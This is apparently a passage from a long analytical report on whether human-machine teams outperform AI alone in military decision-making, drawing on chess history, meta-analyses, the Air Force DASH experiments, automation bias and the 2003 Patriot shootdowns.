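The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that called for inference. Most failures were omissions. In the Cuban scenario, for example, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses but didn't explain how protecting civilians would help exploit them.

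These results don't show that people would do better, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by human planners for comparison. They estimate that a planning team would need a week or more to write one. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which is also helping to build Thunderforge.

Planning is far from having an agreed score. In a check on the grading, four qualified planners graded the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were only deciding whether a brief met requirements that somebody else had written. Agreeing on the requirements themselves is probably harder.

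### Which military decisions have a clear score?

Some military tasks are much closer to chess than campaign planning is. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't always apply to another, so it helps to compare particular decisions:

| Decision | Are the options known? | Is there an agreed score? |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a fighter out of a dive | Yes | Yes, avoid the ground |
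| Searching an area for a submarine | Mostly | Yes, the chance of finding it |
| Choosing where to hit a bridge | Mostly | Mostly, the damage done |
| Deciding whether to hit the bridge | No | No |
| Deciding when to seek a ceasefire | No | No |

Mind Matters uses the submarine search as its example of a narrow problem that a computer can optimise. Even with a clear score, a program may not cope with something new. Hunter and Bowen report in a note that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted the AlphaDogfight results because a simpler threat had fooled an AI that was used to complex ones.

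Open problems also arise in tactical decisions, not only in those made by generals and politicians. Johnson argues that tactical decisions invariably have strategic effects, so limiting AI to the tactical level won't contain its consequences. The bridge strike illustrates his point. A program might choose the aim point and time based only on expected damage, and pick midnight because the air defences are weakest then. If the town has started evacuating at night, the timing is no longer just a technical question.

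## Do human-machine teams win outside chess?

Outside chess, human-machine teams usually don't win by the standard the Pentagon's argument requires. In most experiments, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams did best where the person was the stronger partner. The US Air Force's recent planning experiments found large gains in speed, but the published results don't show whether officers improved on the best machine's plans.

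### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55 percent of the time, and an AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were right 69 percent of the time, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

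So the team achieved augmentation, because it beat people working alone. It did not achieve synergy, which requires beating whichever partner performs better alone. Robert Work's argument depends on synergy. Augmentation matters more when a law or policy requires a person to decide, because the machine can't then be used alone. Lethal force is often subject to such a requirement, but the requirement follows from Work's moral reason for keeping people in charge, not his practical one.

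Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106, which gave them 370 comparisons. To combine scores from very different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is:

g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation of scores

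Teams averaged +0.64 against people alone, but −0.23 against the better of the two partners (95 percent range, −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would outscore about 74 percent of people working alone, but only about 41 percent of performances by the better partner.

The second result varied a great deal with the task and the partners:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner (g) |
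|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as a freestyle chess player does when picking a move. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks was estimated from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Approving or rejecting a proposed target is a decision task, while drafting a campaign plan is closer to a creation task.

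The strength of the partners mattered even more. The hotel-review researchers also tested people on identifying birds, using the same design and an AI with the same accuracy. This time people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

A rough calculation supports them. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, the person, the AI or both would have been right on about 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. Both teams usually had a right answer to choose from, but only the bird-watchers picked it most of the time. Similarly, in freestyle chess, people stopped adding much once the engines were far stronger than the players.

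There are two reasons not to apply these averages directly to war. In more than 95 percent of the comparisons, the person received the AI's advice and made the final choice, which is only one way to organise a team. Most of the studies also measured average performance, but a person who makes several small mistakes could still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

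The losses may have been shrinking by the end of that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023. Language models could plausibly have improved team results further, because people can question them and ask for reasons.

A much larger follow-up found no such improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Again, teams beat people alone (by 0.53) but did worse than the better partner (by 0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

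Only 54 of the roughly 450 experiments measured the AI alone, so about seven in eight could not be used to test for synergy. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for this study. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI from a different company checked another 30 and found no wrong averages or sample sizes.

Some recent teams did achieve synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed simulated stock with advice from a language model and a conventional planning algorithm. They scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people using GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself.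 But GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would leave people fewer errors to correct.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) suggests that people and AI often make different mistakes, but that it is hard to tell which is right. Groups of people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7 percent of 3,957 questions. A perfect referee, like the oracle in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess experiments, would have raised accuracy from 65.3 percent for the AI alone to 78.0 percent. None of the real methods for combining their answers consistently improved accuracy, and people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people without it.

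Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried passing questions to people when the AI wasn't confident. This raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Showing people the AI's two best answers to the low-confidence questions helped more, raising their score from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. That slightly beat the AI's 37.7 percent, but mostly because people accepted its correct suggestions, and they rarely caught its mistakes.

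### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has been testing something close to Work's human-machine collaboration. In 2025 it ran three wargame experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, software developers spent about two weeks building AI tools for military staff, who had to solve problems in a simulated battle.

In DASH 1, held in April, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff made decisions seven times as fast with AI and found three times as many valid solutions. According to the Air Force, the machines made about as many errors as people. But the staff used AI only in the second scenario, so some of the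 improvement may have come from practice.

In DASH 2, held in July, the task was to choose a weapon for each target. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute. Some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gives the example of a tool that might choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover.

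An error like this is easy to miss, and an officer may not have time to look for it. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need more than 50 hours to check one tool's output. In practice, the software would make most of the decisions by choosing a short list for the officer to see.

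The task in DASH 3, in September, was to produce complete plans that might combine aircraft, jamming, cyber attacks and refuelling. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best AI tool produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of them were viable. American, Canadian and British staff took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable.

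The contest was harder for the people than these figures suggest. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the scenario deliberately took the human planners outside their normal training and put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the data and rewritten the briefing so that its software could use them. People did this work before the contest, just as owners prepared opening books for their chess engines in 2014.

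The three experiments compared different things:

| Experiment | Main published comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Staff without AI and staff with AI | Seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | Staff and AI tools | Many more options, about the same accuracy |
| DASH 3 | Staff and AI tools | 48% of plans viable for staff, 97% for the best tool |

DASH 1 tested augmentation, as did the demonstrations at the end of DASH 2, which compared human-only teams with human-machine teams. In DASH 3, the Air Force scored the machines' plans separately, but the published accounts don't include scores for plans that people had reviewed or improved. So none of the three establishes synergy.

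The override condition suggests why that missing score matters. In DASH 2, one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, which left many errors for a person to correct. But if a tool is right 97 percent of the time, a person who catches half its errors and spoils one good plan in fifty would leave the team with about one fewer valid plan in 200 than the tool would produce alone. An officer who picks the best of ten viable plans, though, could make a large difference that a viability score wouldn't capture.

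Later experiments haven't filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the earlier tools in a larger trial. One officer said that his team could now do a task five or six times in the 50 minutes to an hour it had previously taken to do once (Henley 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Another sprint compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures.

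### Too much trust and too little

A team can lose its advantage in two opposite ways. Take a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. A partner who accepts everything it recommends corrects none of its errors, so the team is also right 90 percent of the time, minus whatever the delay costs. A partner who catches half the errors but wrongly rejects one good recommendation in five brings the team down to 77 percent:

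0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.77

A human-machine team beats the machine alone only if the human doubts the machine mostly when it is wrong. A human who trusts the machine too much (automation bias) catches a smaller share of its errors, while one who trusts it too little (algorithm aversion) spoils a larger share of its good choices.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both distrust and excessive trust of AI in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little experience trusted it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate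 their understanding.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

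When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the AI had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

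The result on under-trust is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. But they counted anyone who didn't switch answers as having rejected the advice, and the totals appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with it. Each cadet had five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516, so few of the trials where the cadet and the AI already agreed could have been excluded. The true rate of under-trust could be much lower.

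The experiment is good evidence that some future officers are less easily misled than other people their age. It doesn't prove that military training made the difference, because the cadets were already better at the task during practice, when they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly compared with 52 percent for the civilians. They also took the survey three years after the civilians. The experiment couldn't test whether human-machine teams win, because the AI's advice was right only half the time and so gave no useful information.

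Under-trust has had serious consequences in real operations. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot missile-defence system made the opposite mistake. On 23 March a battery in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, according to *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* in the Los Angeles Times. SpaceNews reports that two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16, and that the following week a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet. The F-16 fired on the Patriot battery, and the two shootdowns killed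 three airmen in total.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the crews had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which waiting for a person to decide could have been fatal. Instead, they engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

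With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate was dangerous. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly aircraft. The same software could be reliable enough for a missile barrage with few friendly aircraft nearby.

A more sceptical crew might not have prevented the losses. The electronic system that was supposed to identify friendly aircraft worked very badly. Patriot batteries also had poor connections to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so an operator who doubted the computer might have had nothing to check it against. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after the shootdowns, attributes them to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

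The automation had also done its main job well. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It still recommended giving operators more control through changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft, which would help even when operators had no time to think. An earlier Army Research Laboratory report had called for more expert crews as well as better operator control, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

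These cases come from a real war, which makes them more relevant than a survey about aircraft silhouettes. They show that putting a person beside an automatic weapon doesn't guarantee useful supervision. But they are only a handful of accidents, and we can't observe how the same invasion would have gone with the Patriots under manual control, so we can't use them to estimate how often a well-run crew would outperform the machine.

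### Does a better process help?

Kasparov's law attributes a human-machine team's success mostly to its process, and some evidence outside chess supports it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent for those using traditional resources.

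*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, in which simply giving doctors access to a language model achieved much less. Doctors with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The two trials used different cases and models, so the better process may not explain the whole improvement.

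Other studies also support keeping the person actively involved. A review of 52 health-care studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* links successful teamwork to asking the AI questions and checking its answers. Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton used their chess engines in much the same way.

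Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better on both tests when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the result. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps.

Explanations are less reliable, and they can make wrong advice more convincing. They made no clear difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, they were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the published results include no such association for synergy. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly protect the clinicians from its bad advice.

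Making the machine more accurate can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a particular problem for a tool like the best one in DASH 3, whose rare errors would be unexpected and hard to notice. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interface design also contributes to over-trust, even among highly trained pilots, and recommends that designers keep systems consistent from one upgrade to the next.

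So there is reasonable support for the idea that a better process makes a better team. There is much less support for the bolder part of Kasparov's law, that a weak human with a good process beats a strong machine. The 2024 meta-analysis found the largest losses where the person was weaker than the AI, and the hotel-review team is a typical example. Even in the clinicians' trial, where the better process added 7 to 10 points, the AI scored higher alone than the teams did. It scored 90 percent, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

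## Does the later history of chess predict war by machines alone?

The later history of chess is a warning that human-machine teams may lose any advantage they have in war as machines improve. It can't show when that would happen in a particular military task, and it doesn't predict a war without people. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to make many of the decisions while people do the physical work. Paul Scharre, who in 2015 used chess to argue that teams would fight best, now relies much more on the argument that people must be responsible for a war and able to stop it.

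### If the centaurs count, so do the engines

If combat is enough like chess for the centaurs' success in 2005 to be evidence about it, then the more recent 2017 results, in which centaurs did no better than engines, are evidence too. Anyone who dismisses the 2017 results because combat is too different from chess needs to explain why the 2005 results still count.

One plausible argument against predicting war by machines alone from the later history of chess is that chess suits machines about as well as any contest could, with fixed rules, full information and unlimited practice. If people could help a machine even there, they should be able to help it more in a war, where it will make more mistakes. The machines' eventual success at chess is also weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere.

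But the same features of chess also helped Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton learn when to doubt their engines. War will make a machine err more often, but it will also make its errors harder for a person to recognise and leave less time to correct them. Chess can't show which change is larger.

The chess record does support the override condition, which explains both the 2005 and 2017 results. But this condition is a much weaker claim than Scharre's 2015 claim that human-machine teams would be the best in combat, because it leaves open whether a military machine still makes enough errors for a human partner to help.

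### What could be saved from the analogy

One could argue that the analogy holds only for a period. Twenty years passed between Deep Blue's win over Kasparov and the 2017 tournament. If dogfighting followed the same timetable from the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, human-AI teams would lose any advantage over AI alone by about 2040. But this timetable comes from a single game, and nobody has shown that a pilot and a dogfighting AI together beat the AI alone even now.

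One can also limit the analogy to some tasks, as Phillips-Levine and colleagues do. They ask for human questioning in slow intelligence work but not in air combat, where they want operators to practise "neglect benevolence", which means deliberately leaving an AI wingman alone. Chess partly supports this distinction, because people stayed useful for longer in correspondence games than in freestyle. But having days to think only delayed the point at which they stopped being useful. If people have a lasting role in slow military work, it must be because of something about the work other than its pace, such as goals that change or evidence that the machine doesn't have.

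The safest version of the analogy keeps only the general point that organisation matters. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, made the same point about the German blitzkrieg, which needed new doctrine, organisation and training as well as tanks, radios and aeroplanes. The point is sound, but it was already known from military history. It also doesn't establish whether humans or machines should make the decisions, since Dennis Breder had a good process in the 2007 freestyle final and mostly let his engine play alone.

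Lohn accepted in 2020 that computers alone played the best chess, but he thought the game still suggested that AI wouldn't replace soldiers. He based this on having found only three spectators at a world computer championship in Stockholm, while millions watched the human championship online. This is a weak argument, because people watch human chess for pleasure, and governments don't fight wars to entertain people. His other inference is more useful. The best human players have become more evenly matched, perhaps because computers help the weaker side find playable moves. AI might help weaker armed forces in the same way, which would be bad for the United States.

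### Machine heads and human bodies

A chess engine that chooses every move may still need a person to move the pieces. In 1997, members of IBM's team sat across from Kasparov and did this for Deep Blue.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect much of war to look like this. They begin with the history of AI. Early researchers expected the problems people find hard, such as chess and mathematics, to be the hardest to automate, but seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder. People do these things without knowing how, so they can't easily turn the skill into instructions. In a podcast about the article, they gave the example of finding a coffee cup in an office, which a robot still couldn't do in 2023.

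They think military successes have hidden this problem because most of them were in the air, where there are few obstacles and no objects to handle. On land, a robot has to cope with mud, snow, forests and staircases. At sea, people have to load the weapons and service the engines. But a computer can already combine reports from drones, satellites and cameras to identify and rank targets faster than a person could. For an artillery battery, this suggests that people will tow, place and load the guns while a machine decides where to fire them.

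Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software assigns goods to wherever they will be quickest to collect, rather than to fixed places, so the workers couldn't find them without it. A handheld device shows them what to fetch and where it is.

In combat, the change might happen without anyone deciding on it. Imagine a squad whose headsets mark possible threats. The system is usually right, and it draws on sensors the soldiers can't see. A soldier who ignores a warning puts the others at risk. After enough correct warnings, the squad starts treating the machine's advice as an order, and eventually the army may require soldiers to obey it.

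Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this has already happened with C-RAM, a computer-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Scharre had cited C-RAM as a model centaur. American doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, mainly to protect friendly aircraft and troops, but if the operator almost never refuses, the machine is effectively in charge.

People may well defer to machines in this way, but forces that do so won't necessarily win. If a squad follows every machine recommendation, its decisions are only as good as the machine's. So a minotaur should beat a centaur only where the override condition already fails, and Sparrow and Henschke don't measure where it fails. The warehouse is also a weak precedent, because Amazon controls the shelves and nobody is trying to hide the goods or attack the staff.

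They accept part of this objection. They write that machines would already be better than humans at directing war if it were only a matter of moving units on a screen. An AI general isn't yet feasible because simulations don't represent weapons, terrain and people accurately enough for a program to learn from them. They think better simulations could remove this obstacle.

A minotaur would not mean war by machines alone either. A squad that takes orders from an AI might belong to a company commanded by a human captain, so the same force could be a minotaur at one level and a centaur at another. Sparrow and Henschke presume that civilian leaders would set the aims of the war even if an AI served as general.

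### Scharre's reply to the minotaur

Scharre accepted most of this when he and Sparrow discussed it in the U.S. Army War College podcast *AI* (2023). He agreed that machines had turned out to be better at office work than at emptying a wastepaper basket. He also gave up the chess example, saying that the best players had been human-machine teams for a time, but now "the human just gets in the way".

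He replied that people still have a choice. China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, although the technology is much the same. In some tasks, he said, only performance matters. Others should perhaps stay with people, "not because the machines cannot do them but because they should not". He suggested that these might include decisions about the use of force, which he called the essence of the military profession.

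Sparrow doubted that this choice would last through a war. If an enemy hands command to AI and starts winning, it will be hard to keep refusing to do the same on the grounds that it feels dehumanising. Returning command to humans could also be difficult, since generals who never command in a real war will lose the skill. But Sparrow also held that no machine should decide to start a war.

He also described asking defence audiences who expected AI to outperform people whether they would build their next submarines with no room for a crew. Few said they would. They may have trusted the machines less than they claimed, or they may have wanted a person on board for reasons unrelated to performance.

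### How Scharre's use of chess changed

In March 2015, Scharre told armed forces to "take a cue" from advanced chess, in which he said human-machine teams played better than people or machines alone. He wrote that "human judgment will always be required in combat". His main reason was that machines fail badly outside the situations their designers planned for, while people adapt. He made an exception for major advances in methods such as neural networks, and within three years AlphaZero had used a neural network to teach itself chess.

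His book *Army of None* put more weight on ethics. CNAS's *Army of None* (2018), a summary, says the book supports using the technology where it makes war more precise and humane, "but without surrendering human judgment".

By 2023, Scharre was using games to make almost the opposite point about performance. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023), adapted from his next book, *Four Battlegrounds*, describes how AlphaZero combines attacks across the board and sacrifices pieces early for a later advantage. He concluded from chess and other games that machines can "dramatically outperform humans in command and control". He still wanted the military to experiment with teams, and warned that the machines' trouble with small changes to the rules could be fatal in combat.

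In *Hyperwar*, another extract from the book, Scharre went further and wrote that as machines advance, "the centaur model of human-machine teaming may no longer work". Kasparov had suggested replacing it with a "shepherd model", in which machines are the experts and people oversee them. But Scharre worried that a war might become too fast to oversee. People might still choose to start it and then find they couldn't control or end it.

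In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, Scharre said there was probably value in human control of war "even if AI is cognitively better". He had wanted people in charge since 2015, but his main reason had changed. He originally relied on human-machine teams performing better, a claim that chess could support. His later argument doesn't need that support, and the success of chess engines is now part of what worries him.

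### Reasons that would survive a better machine

A reason for keeping a person depends on performance if it would no longer hold once the machine became better than any person at the decision.

Scharre's favourite example fails this test. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to respond. He knew the system was new and might not work, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The story is an argument for having a person there only because Petrov's judgment was better than the machine's. It would no longer be one if a machine could reason about the odd number of missiles and check the radars as well as he did.

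The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that today's language models might do that. Scharre agreed that they might, but asked how reliably. Nobody has examples of real nuclear surprise attacks to train or test them on. If a model estimated a 70 percent chance of an attack, there would be no good way to check whether such estimates were right 70 percent of the time. So even if a model were better than Petrov, nobody would have good reason to believe it.

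Other reasons pass the test. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey the rules of war better than people do. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that even a justified decision to harm someone leaves a moral burden, which should stay with the people who decided. Scharre, who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, admits that it is unfair for a few soldiers to carry this burden for a whole country, but wonders whether wars would become more likely or more deadly if nobody felt that burden.

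Not everyone accepts that a person must decide. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) warns against trusting company promises but says that stubborn pessimism about the technology is no better than blind optimism.

Controlling escalation depends only partly on how well the machines perform. Scharre compares a war between fast machines to stock trading, where algorithms have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too quickly, but two countries at war have no referee to call a timeout. Even if both sides' machines fight very well, their leaders need time to negotiate and a way to stop the fighting.

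Human responsibility for an attack does not require a centaur, however. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which are meant to keep people responsible for an autonomous weapon without involving them at every moment. Deveraux (2026) argues that American policy should define human judgment for the whole process of an attack rather than focus on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. A commander could be fully responsible under such rules for a weapon that operated alone.

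Requiring a person to approve each decision may lead to more errors. In the earlier example of a machine that errs 1 percent of the time, the human partner adds about 15 bad decisions in every thousand. That would be a serious drawback in missile defence, but most people would gladly accept it for a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Commitments to human control of nuclear launches don't depend on whether human-machine teams outperform machines alone. According to Scharre, the United States and China agreed under President Biden that people should keep control of such decisions, and Britain and France have made similar statements.

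### How long could teams stay ahead?

The case for a short period begins with arithmetic. The partner in that example stops helping once the machine's error rate falls below a threshold of about 3.8 percent. If the machine starts with an error rate of e, and the rate halves every H years, the team's advantage lasts for:

years = H × log₂(e / 0.038)

A machine that starts at 10 percent reaches the threshold after about 1.4 halvings, and one that starts at 30 percent after about three. If each halving takes five years, the team has about seven years in the first case and fifteen in the second. If each takes one year, the team has less than a year and a half in the first case and about three years in the second. These rates are invented, but they show why faster progress matters so much. Armed forces usually need more than a few years to develop an aircraft and train people to use it.

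Speed could end the human-machine team's advantage even sooner. Scharre quotes Work asking what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Suppose a machine gets 80 percent of its decisions right, while a team would get 93.2 percent right with enough time. The machine does better if more than about one in seven of the team's decisions come too late.

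Military use of AI is also growing quickly. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, using AI to help combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. It predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents, which take actions themselves, within a few years. The number of targets shows how widely the United States uses AI, but it does not show whether officers improved on the AI's plans. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, call the Iran war the country's first full-scale AI war but say that key details remain largely hidden.

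The best argument for a longer period is that the error rate in war can go back up when an enemy changes its equipment or tactics, whereas chess engines kept improving at a game that stayed the same. Scharre gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games of Dota 2, a team-based video game. Whenever the game's developer added a character or changed the map, the researchers had to adapt the program by hand. Newer models can often learn a rule change by reading about it, which weakens this 2019 example, but they can't read about a trick the enemy hasn't used yet.

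Suppose a machine normally errs on 1 percent of its decisions but on 30 percent after a surprise. The same partner loses about 1.5 good decisions per hundred in normal times and gains 13.6 after a surprise. If q is the share of decisions made after a surprise, the partner is worth having when:

0.136q > 0.0148(1 − q)

That is true once q is above about 0.10. A person could therefore be useless nine days out of ten and still be worth keeping, provided the surprise doesn't fool the person too. The person would do even better by leaving the machine alone until something looked wrong.

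Physical distance also gives people some time to make decisions. Scharre expects that an exchange of missiles would take hours and a ground invasion at least days, however fast the computers were. That time doesn't help someone aiming a gun, but it is enough for a government to reconsider its targets or offer a ceasefire.

Militaries could be slow to remove people even after they stop improving the results. Scharre points out that Air Force drone pilots wear flight suits in cockpits on the ground because being a pilot is part of their identity. Habits like this could keep people in their jobs for years, as the chess world has kept human players for different reasons.

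In the 2025 interview, Scharre guessed that small swarms of drones might join military operations in 15 to 20 years, and that battles too fast for people to manage might come in 30 or 40 years. He expected cyber warfare to reach that speed much sooner. He also said that AI was already doing things he had once expected around 2040.
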